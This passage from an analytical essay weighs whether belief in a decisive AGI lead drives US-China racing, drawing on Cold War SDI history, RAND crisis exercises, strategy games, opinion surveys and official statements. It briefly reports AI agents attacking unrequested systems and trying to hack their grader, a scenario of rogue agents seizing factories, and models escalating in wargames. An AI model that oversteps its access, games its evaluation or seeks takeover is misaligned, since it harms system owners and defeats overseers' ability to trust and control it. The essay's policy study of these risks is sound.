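The sceptics got a plan of their own after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Mikhail Gorbachev offered large cuts in Soviet missiles but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days later, the Soviet leadership asked for ways to defeat a shield. Engineers studied missiles whose engines would burn out sooner, leaving less time to hit them, and missiles that would spin so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. In one design, the large SS-18 missile carried eight separate second stages, so it would become eight targets early in its flight. Other projects were for weapons to attack the shield's satellites.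 Most of these projects used proven technology and were fairly cheap.

By 1987 the Soviet leadership therefore had good reason to think it could meet Jervis's cost test by defeating the shield for less than the Americans would spend on it. That year Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The dates make it less certain that the countermeasures explain his decision.

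| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **July 1985** | The Soviet leadership approves programmes to match SDI. |
| **October 1986** | The Reykjavik summit fails over SDI. The leadership asks for countermeasures. |
| **February 1987** | Gorbachev offers a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles. |
| **July 1987** | The countermeasure programmes go before the Defence Council. |
| **December 1987** | Gorbachev and Reagan sign the treaty. |

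Gorbachev made his offer in February, five months before the Defence Council saw the countermeasure programmes, so the finished plans cannot explain it. Earlier doubts might explain it, since Velikhov's commission had reported years before and some of the projects dated from 1984. Podvig thinks the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms reductions, which would explain the December signing better than the February offer.

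Gorbachev had other reasons to want the treaty. It removed American missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet targets at very short notice, a threat that Podvig says the Soviet Union took extremely seriously. The leadership also worried about the cost of the military, although Podvig finds that moving money to the civilian economy did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988.

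The talks changed what the Soviet Union was willing to build, and they seem to have influenced its space-based laser program more than technical doubts did. In early 1987 it was preparing to launch Skif-DM, a test model of the laser weapon. That February, officials cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons tests, probably because they would have undermined the Soviet position in the negotiations. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit in May because of a software error, and by September all work on its successor had stopped.

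Another popular explanation is that SDI forced the Soviet Union into a technological race it could not afford. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, always felt that SDI played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig's evidence counts heavily against the economic explanation. The most expensive Soviet projects predated SDI, and most of the others never got beyond research on paper. He concludes that SDI made arms control harder. But Kataev's papers document weapons programmes better than they document Gorbachev's private fears, so they cannot rule out that SDI worried him into negotiating.

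Doubt about SDI most likely made it safe for Gorbachev to drop his demand, and the talks gave him a reason to do so. Podvig argues that the two reinforced each other. Without the talks, he thinks, doubt would have led to a different arms race, in which the Soviet Union built anti-satellite weapons and more advanced missiles. These would have made the nuclear balance less stable even if SDI had never worked. One project from this period, a gliding warhead meant to evade missile defences, survived the end of the Soviet Union, and Russia tested it again in 2004.

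### How far the comparison with AI holds

Historians have studied these four cases closely because they were turning points. A race that faded because both governments lost interest would give them much less to write about, so doubt about a weapon may calm rivalries more often than these cases suggest. The causes are also hard to separate. Jervis finds it discouraging that, after a century of research, scholars still cannot tell leaders what they should have done to avoid the First World War.

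The cases are also not a long record of failed predictions. Only two involved a state that actually held the lead: the atomic monopoly and the three-year American lead in hydrogen bombs. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened in *n* similar trials, gives 1/(*n* + 2), which for two trials is 25 per cent. In the earlier example where losing a decisive race was ruinous, a leader would race if the chance that the lead was decisive was above about 4 per cent, and it would take 23 failures to bring the estimate below that. The exact figures mean little, because the rule assumes that the cases are alike and that the leader starts out knowing nothing. But a leader who fears ruin could know this history well and still race.

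AI also differs from these weapons in ways that make the history less reassuring. An atomic bomb does not help anyone design the next one, whereas a lead in AI might grow as AI takes over the research. The Soviet Union also had time to respond to SDI. Its experts did not expect even prototype beam weapons before about 2000, and new Soviet missiles could have carried the countermeasures from the mid-1990s. Counting from Reagan's speech, the shield would have taken about 17 years and the response about 12, so the response would have been ready about five years before the shield. If AI had let the Americans build the shield in eight years and the Soviet response had still taken 12, the Soviet Union would have been vulnerable for four years.

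A lead in AI might also be easier to use than the atomic monopoly was. Truman could have exploited that monopoly only by killing, or threatening to kill, enormous numbers of people. A government with much better AI might be able to disable a rival's networks or weapons with few deaths. If so, it would have less reason to hesitate, and American restraint from 1945 to 1949 is a poor guide to how it would act.

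A government that held back on AI would also give up more than the United States would have by forgoing the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee could point out that the bomb had no known or foreseen non-military uses, but AI could bring large benefits in medicine and industry. A government therefore has peaceful reasons to keep building AI, and its rival may be unable to tell whether it is acting on those reasons or trying to gain a decisive lead.

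## What people choose in crisis exercises and surveys

Designers of crisis exercises can give many groups the same imaginary crisis and observe how people with different beliefs respond. Historians can't rerun July 1914 to see how generals would have acted if they had believed that defense had the advantage.

### A Chinese crash programme, seen from Washington

The most direct evidence comes from RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise, which Predd and colleagues ran six times and reported in October 2025. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor asks the participants what the president should do. In the first turn, they learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support.

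Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and wanted it so quickly that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. This belief also affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but might make a crisis with China more dangerous. People who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed America up. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an entente with China.

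RAND's game model predicts roughly this split, but in its one-time version the shared danger stops mattering once the rival races. These players had just heard that China was racing, and the safety-minded ones still let the danger guide their choices, presumably because they hoped to talk China out of its programme. A real president could try that, although the model doesn't include that option.

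Participants also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage. So at least some had not made up their minds, and a leader's belief in a decisive lead might form during the crisis, based on whatever briefings arrive. In the scenario, a company that wants government help reports that AGI exists, and participants saw that they would have to judge whether such claims were true.

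### Why belief and choice might go together anyway

The players already had their own beliefs about whether a lead would be decisive, as well as their own politics and opinions of China, and any of these could have driven their choices. No one tested the effect of the belief by telling half the players that a lead would be decisive and the other half that it would not.

Suppose 100 people play, and half are hawks who distrust China in general. Each hawk has an 80 per cent chance of thinking a lead would be decisive and, separately, an 80 per cent chance of favouring an aggressive response. For everyone else, both chances are 20 per cent. Of the 50 people who believe a lead would be decisive, 34 (68 per cent) will favour aggression, compared with 16 (32 per cent) of the 50 who doubt it. Yet in this example the belief has no effect on anyone's choice.

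Causation could also run the other way. A participant who already wants a crash programme has to justify it to colleagues, and may say that "whoever gets there first wins for good" because that is about the best argument available.

The format makes these possibilities hard to rule out. *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on another exercise in the series, explains that each session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who need no preparation. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts use the notes to work out which judgments the group's recommendations depended on. The evidence about participants' beliefs therefore comes from the same conversation as the evidence about their choices.

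Players who talk to each other also influence one another's answers, so researchers learn less from a group exercise than from interviewing the same number of people separately. If 78 people play in six groups of 13, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the results are about as informative as 17 independent interviews.

Writing for RAND about its series of exercises, Rich Girven reports 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, and describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. RAND doesn't present the series as a test of cause and effect. Its researchers made small changes to "Robot Insurgency" between runs and put off comparing trends until they had enough runs of each scenario.

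The players are generally closer to government decision-making than most research subjects. Of the 50 people in the four "Robot Insurgency" runs, seven were current or former senior principals in the US government, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts.

"Robot Insurgency" gives somewhat better evidence that beliefs can change what officials want to do about China. It begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players said an attack by China would be an act of war and call for a response strong enough to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to stop it spreading, and they thought the government could not pursue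 both responses.

In the second turn, all the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The exercise gives them this information, so their temperament can't explain why they received it. But they also learn that the agents have spread around the world and taken over factories, which makes the crisis worse as well as clearer. A belief about who launched an attack also differs from a belief about whether a lead in AI would be decisive.

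### Games with a team on the other side

China's crash programme in "Two Moonshots" is scripted, so China never makes a decision. In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers began developing in 2018, other players can respond. Its four teams typically represent AI companies and the governments of countries such as China and the United States, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

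*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Companies usually sided with their own governments. Races often ended with the losing bloc using military action to stop the winner from deploying "radically transformative AI", the game's term for the technology the players are trying to build. The commitment problem would lead one to expect this kind of preventive attack.

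But several teams often reached the technology at the same time, and stealing model weights or research secrets was one of the most common moves. So the losing side was resorting to force even though the winner's lead often turned out to be small or nonexistent. First-time players couldn't know that, and real governments won't have been through it before either.

The findings come from structured interviews with the three senior facilitators, so they are better evidence that these events kept recurring than of how often. Much of what a sceptic would want to test is also built into the game. All the teams set out to build radically transformative AI, and the designers aim partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The game can't show that states would choose to race, though it may show what tends to happen once they do.

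Moderators' judgments also affect how these games unfold. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. He may well be right, but this was his judgment rather than a decision by the players running China.

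Running the games made the facilitators more worried that fears about AI could start a war, and more willing to accept China "winning", especially under an agreement that guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. They now consider guarantees for both democratic and non-democratic governments critical to a good outcome. In the game models, such a guarantee raises the loser's payoff, *B*. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that deception was common even when teams had agreed to slow down. The guarantee would also face the commitment problem, which is worst when the winner could disarm everyone else.

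A team playing China may not act much like China. The facilitators noticed that even American citizens had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other. Playing the leaders of a foreign one-party state is presumably harder for them.

In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation between American and Chinese teams. The Americans thought they were signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. This is only one simulation, but it provides evidence about what each side thinks the other believes, which an exercise with only American participants can't. A government that slowed its AI work to reassure a rival could be misread in the same way.

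### What Americans say about leading in AI

Opinion surveys reach far more people than exercises do, and their samples are more representative. But most respondents will never advise a president. Their views still matter in a democracy, because leaders have to pay for an AI race and defend it at elections.

In spring 2025, researchers asked a representative sample of 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37 per cent gave it ten out of ten and 72 per cent gave it at least six. The corresponding figures for concern about China leading were 38 and 72 per cent.

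People who said they were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, even after adjusting for sex, education and age. They were not clearly more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that many Americans want to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, while their worry about China comes from the wider rivalry. If so, much of that worry would remain even if everyone agreed a lead in AI could never be decisive.

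One comparison is weak support for this conclusion. Familiarity here meant knowing about applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars, and a person can use ChatGPT every day without considering whether AGI could disarm a nuclear power. Knowing more might also alarm some people and reassure others, which would leave the average unchanged.

In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in developing AI, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too important or not at all important. These figures suggest less enthusiasm than the RAND result, but the two surveys used different scales, so the difference may not reflect a change in opinion.

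When Americans were asked who was ahead in AI, 36 per cent said China, 12 per cent said the United States, and a third were unsure. The groups most likely to say China was ahead cared less about leading than other groups did, which is the opposite of what one might expect if Americans thought falling behind would be ruinous.

| | Say China is more advanced | Say leading is extremely or very important |
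|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 31% | 50% |
| **Women** | 41% | 36% |
| **Republicans and those leaning Republican** | 30% | 54% |
| **Democrats and those leaning Democratic** | 43% | 34% |

Group averages can mislead about individuals, and party loyalty could explain much of this, since President Trump has made AI dominance a goal. Leading in today's AI is also different from being first to AGI. Still, these answers look more like national pride or general attitudes to technology than fear of being disarmed. The age gap is even wider than the party gap, with 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over saying that leading was extremely or very important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30.

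Neither survey made respondents weigh leading in AI against other goals. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a Change Research poll that did. In April 2026, a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might give China the lead. Republicans were less supportive, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. A March 2025 poll had found majorities for stricter rules at home and also for keeping the American lead and slowing China down.

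These voters want to lead but would put safety first, apparently without waiting for China to adopt the same rules. In the game models, a government would choose this only if it thought that second place was tolerable or that its own caution would reduce the danger. Probably few respondents had either thought in mind. They could have taken "potentially ceding the lead" to mean worse chatbots and fewer jobs, and a voter who accepted that might answer differently if told that the loser could no longer defend itself.

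### Students at two Chinese universities

Comparable evidence from China is scarce. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Many graduates of these universities go on to influential careers, so the sample resembles a future elite more than the Chinese public.

Eighty per cent of the students thought AI would do more good than harm, and only 17 per cent thought it could threaten human survival, although half expected it to become more intelligent than people. More opposed a six-month worldwide pause on large AI systems (43 per cent) than supported one (35 per cent). But only 26 per cent agreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 61 per cent disagreed.

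Students who think safety requires cooperation ought to be open to a deal, which could ease the security dilemma. But they seem to see only a modest danger, and in the game models restraint is harder when the shared harm is small. Whether they would want China to race depends on how much they think it would lose by coming second, which the survey did not cover.

The students may also not have answered candidly. Their answers were anonymous, but they had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid. Corvino and Li point out that the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States were politically sensitive, and that the answers matched the government's preferences.

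In American polls from 2023, 71 per cent of adults disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China, and 59 per cent of voters supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare. Many Americans apparently want both to limit China's progress and to make agreements with it.

### The 2019 experiment on arms-race messages

An older study by the research centre GovAI, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), came closer to testing what causes such views. Its American respondents all read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The researchers then gave some of them, chosen at random, one of three short news articles.

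| Article | Message | Person quoted |
|---|---|---|
| **Pro-nationalist** | The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. | A senior National Security Council official |
| **Risks of an arms race** | The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. | Elon Musk |
| **One common humanity** | The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. | Stephen Hawking, on using AI for the good of all people |

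Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. Their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and 29 per cent of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. Only the article quoting Musk made a clear difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The researchers concluded that anyone warning about an arms race has to explain that the two policies conflict.

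The Musk result is fragile. The Hawking article gave the same warning about war and had no clear effect, so perhaps the speaker mattered, the appeal to humanity weakened the warning, or the Musk result was due to chance. Three articles and two statements gave six chances to find an effect. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one was about 26 per cent.

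Even taken at face value, the experiment shows how people respond to hearing more about the danger of racing, which is *c* in the game models. The nationalist article was about the prize, but it urged the country to stay ahead without claiming that the winner could disarm or permanently dominate the loser, so the experiment can't show how people would react to that claim. The control group also read that an arms race was under way, so the study could not measure the effect of being told this either.

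### Which surveys measure belief in a decisive lead

None of the survey questions above directly measures belief in a decisive first-mover advantage. People can want their country to lead in AI for the same reasons they want it to lead in medicine or win the most Olympic medals.

| | Closest question | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **RAND** | How important is American leadership, and how worrying would a Chinese lead be? | Why people care, and what they would give up |
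| **Pew Research Center** | How important is it to lead, and who is ahead? | How long a lead would last and what its holder could do |
| **Swartz** | Would you accept stricter rules even if China might take the lead? | How bad losing the lead would be |
| **Corvino and Li** | Will AI be safe without cooperation between China and the United States? | Whether it matters who comes first |
| ***AI policy and U.S.-China relations*** | Should the United States invest in military AI so as not to fall behind? | Whether it could catch up later |

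When Pew asked whether AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, 51 per cent said it would and 7 per cent thought it would narrow the gap. This question at least concerns lasting differences in national wealth, but someone could expect AI to leave poor countries further behind and still think that China and the United States will stay level.

A better survey would ask for probabilities. If one country built AGI a year before any other, how likely is it that it could destroy the second country's nuclear forces without suffering retaliation? How likely is it that it would still be far ahead ten years later? A third question could ask respondents how the other country's leaders would answer the first two. The first two questions would separate fear of being disarmed from fear of being left behind, and the third would show whether people who doubt that a lead would be decisive think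 their rivals doubt it too.

### An experiment that would separate belief from temperament

Even good probability questions would only show that belief and choice are correlated. To test whether the belief affects the choice, researchers would have to vary the belief at random. They could give officials, military officers and policy advisers in several countries the same crisis scenario, and randomly assign each participant one of two intelligence assessments. In one, analysts conclude that the first state to reach AGI will be able to disarm its rivals, and in the other, that rivals will catch up within months and their nuclear forces will survive.

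Both versions should describe the same technology with the same risk of accidents, so that doubt about the lead isn't confused with doubt about the technology.

The assessment should also separately vary what the rival's leaders believe, which gives four groups. The most informative group would read that a lead would not be decisive but that the rival thinks it would be. In the earlier calculations, a doubter in that position usually had to race anyway. If real officials chose not to race, persuading just one side that a lead would not be decisive would be worth much more than those calculations suggest.

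Participants would choose privately, before any discussion, among options such as a crash programme, sabotage, offering mutual inspections and spending on defences. They would also state how likely they thought a decisive lead was, because some would not believe the briefing. Suppose the alarming version raised that estimate by 20 percentage points on average and support for a crash programme by 10. Each extra point of belief would then add about half a point of support, provided the briefing affected support only by changing that belief.

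The main practical obstacle is recruiting enough participants. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support from 40 to 60 per cent, at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 95 people reading each version. To detect a rise from 40 to 50 per cent, they would need about 385. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France with 15 to 20 senior officials each. This shows that senior people will take part, but even with 60 of them, split into two equal groups, researchers could reliably detect only effects of around 35 percentage points or more.

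Researchers could use language models to add as many players as they want to crisis exercises. NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait in which human participants formed one committee of senior American security officials and GPT-4 played another. Treating such players as stand-ins for leaders is risky. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that language models escalate in wargames because of the objectives the game sets, whereas other researchers blame the models' training data. The article's own games specified no goals and let players write their own moves. Both features differed from an earlier study, and each case was run only a few times, so the results could not show which difference mattered. A game's objectives could also distort human players' choices if the rules instruct them to win a race.

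Chinese officials would be the hardest group to recruit and the least free to answer honestly. A list experiment would give them some protection. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "China should sabotage a foreign AGI project that is about to succeed". If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 1.9, about 40 per cent agree with the sensitive one. Respondents who agree with only some of the statements don't reveal which ones. The method needs even larger samples, and the Chinese government would probably still have to permit the study.

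Heads of government would not take part either, so the experiment would mostly measure the people who brief them. That may matter less than it seems, because the players in "Two Moonshots" wanted someone to tell them whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage before they decided what to recommend, and a president would probably ask the same question.

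## What governments and AI companies say and do

For years, advisers, company heads and essayists have been telling American presidents what reaching AGI first would bring. It is easier to find these claims than to tell who believes them.

### How the idea spread under Biden

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt warned that the United States was not prepared. It recommended quintupling Pentagon spending on AI and tightening controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The next year Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the country needed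 as large a lead as possible. A large lead need not be decisive, though, and a state could want one simply to have better weapons and richer companies.

Transformer dates the bolder idea to the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Three beliefs then became popular together in policy circles: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. The article traces them to a group of technology leaders, foundations and research centres, including Schmidt, RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, gave money to both research centres and also funds Transformer, as the publication discloses.

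The evidence of what Biden's officials believed is weaker. Transformer quotes none of them predicting lasting dominance. It relies partly on Axios reporters, who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's top officials came back to China, and that the aim of every move was to keep China from getting there first. The government also imposed its main controls on chip exports in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, so the excitement that followed the release cannot explain why the controls began. Some officials may have held the idea earlier. One of the people behind the controls, Jason Matheny, had previously researched existential risk at Oxford.

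In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. This recommendation comes closer to claiming that a lead would be decisive, because it treats AGI as the end of a race and compares it to the atomic bomb. But the commissioners did not say how long a lead would last or what its holder could do with it. The comparison doesn't settle either question, since the American atomic monopoly lasted four years and gave Washington little control over Moscow.

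### Dominance as market share

Donald Trump kept the language of a race, but David Sacks, his appointee then in charge of AI policy at the White House, said the United States would win if the world ran on American technology instead of Chinese. Sriram Krishnan, whom Trump appointed as a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

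The US administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by claiming that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. Its measures are for selling American technology widely, removing regulations and building data centres faster. They suggest that "dominance" here means dominating the market, which a country can do without being able to disarm anyone, rather than Bostrom's world domination.

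Trump's own statements are more ambiguous. In September 2026, amid calls for a slowdown, he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was leading China and everyone else. He could have meant that the winner would rule the world, or only that the century's biggest industry would be American. The second reading is slightly more likely, because he was arguing that regulation would help China overtake the United States.

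Members of his cabinet have been no more precise. In clips that Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* played in June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was substantially behind and that he wanted to keep the lead, which is ordinary talk about leadership. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country could not lose "the AI arms race". That implies losing would be terrible, but he didn't explain why.

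American officials who talk about superintelligence may now mean any kind of AI, including a chatbot. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for all AI, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears a Chinese lead more openly than most people in the industry, yet he wants the leading companies to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. The first is that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more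 capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

He proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have. Anthropic committed to do this whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law prevents such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

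Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), he would keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China but acknowledges that a worldwide slowdown requires Chinese cooperation. He repeated in November that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and proposed legal speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026). In the game models' terms, he thinks the racing reward and the shared cost are both very large.

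Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research while keeping America ahead, but Chinese models are only about three to eight months behind. If American companies halved their speed while Chinese companies kept theirs, a six-month lead would be gone in 12 months, and the Americans would have gained six extra months. However they spread out the slowdown, they cannot gain more time than their lead without falling behind. Chinese companies might also slow down if they had fewer new American models to copy, but probably not by enough.

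Slowing down by a year or two therefore requires China to slow down as well, either by agreement or because it lacks chips. Amodei wants to pursue both an agreement and chip restrictions, but the restrictions give Beijing reason to think that any agreement would leave it behind. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that makes second place permanent, and that Washington must be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal.

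Critics fault Amodei's plan both for helping China and for antagonizing it. Leavy (2026) calls the plan a gift to China in the title of an UnHerd article. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called it a Cold War playbook. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it "militarily existential".

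Bauschard makes the most useful criticism in *The Race to What?* (2026). He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Like Katzke and Futerman, he doubts that the United States could count on controlling an AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors.

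### Who gains from the story of a race

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown could help Anthropic keep its lead. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who both run competing companies, welcomed the proposal, and they would have had less reason to welcome it if it mainly helped Anthropic.

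Other examples look more clearly self-serving. Transformer recounts that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to Trump on the Action Plan, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

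Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says winning requires keeping advanced chips from China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's view of the race suits its business, but that doesn't settle which view is right.

People can sincerely hold a belief that they profit from. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's survival was at stake, then started a fund, now worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in chips, energy and data centres. He has put money behind his forecast, but those investments would also do well if AI turned out to be an ordinary boom industry. Giving up revenue is better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this by restricting access to their models in China, although they may also be trying to prevent the models from being copied.

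Transformer's article draws on research its author did with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues cite the same research when they discuss lobbying. The three works are therefore closer to one body of evidence than to three independent ones. The individual cases of lobbying are well documented, but they show only that companies found the story useful. They are much weaker evidence about what China's leaders want.

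### What Beijing appears to want

Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that the United States and China are racing. At least in public, China's leaders neither talk nor act as if they were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He warns that the story could become self-fulfilling.

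Chinese official texts mostly suggest that Beijing is not racing to build AGI first. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's main national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 includes only a cautious line about exploring ways to develop general AI. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those technologies transformed every country that adopted them, but they didn't let the first adopter disarm the others. The Week's *Is China winning the AI race?* quotes RAND's Karson Elmgren, who likewise thinks Beijing cares more about "concrete problems like economic growth and industrial upgrading".

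The spending figures are less convincing. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese company Zhipu AI raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI. But Zhipu is fairly small, and the comparison leaves out large companies such as Alibaba, which can pay for AI from their own profits. Stronger evidence is that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led sprint to AGI would probably need.

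The strongest reply is that China's behaviour may reflect its limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of the consultancy Concordia AI doubts that China is racing, partly because it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scaling up when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. But a government that wanted superintelligence and lacked the chips might also release cheap models, spread AI through its factories and stay close behind the leader until it had the resources to race. While chips are scarce, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether China is seeking superintelligence or only trying to follow closely.

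Public documents are also weak evidence about a secretive government. A trailing state that thought a lead would be decisive would have good reason not to say so, because it would want the leader to relax. And the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Company heads don't speak for the Communist Party, but some ideas held by American company heads in 2017 later became popular in Washington, even though they didn't speak for the government then.

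In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for exports of open-source technology. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

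Rendall and colleagues had argued that neither country matches the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The draft moves China a step in that direction, but its exemptions fit poorly with a belief that whoever has the best AI will rule. A government with that belief would first stop its companies from giving away their best models. The draft looks more like a response to American controls, or a bargaining chip, though it would also give Beijing the legal tools to block access to China's best models later.

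### What conduct reveals

Profit, prestige and lobbying can all make countries hurry, so fast progress and heavy spending are weak evidence that they believe a lead would be decisive. Better evidence comes from choices that people who hold that belief should make differently from people who want sales or status.

| Choice | If leaders think a lead would be decisive | If they mainly want sales, growth or prestige |
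|---|---|---|
| **Selling advanced chips to the rival** | Refuse, unless sales keep the rival dependent | Sell when it pays |
| **Releasing model weights** | Keep the best models secret | Release them to win users |
| **Using scarce chips** | Concentrate them in one project | Spread them among companies and industries |
| **Pausing development** | Pause briefly, or only if the rival does too | Pause when accidents threaten customers or reputation |
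| **Negotiating** | Accept limits only with strict inspection | Accept whatever rules suit their own companies |

Chip sales are the best test of American beliefs so far. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China, with conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently tried to race.

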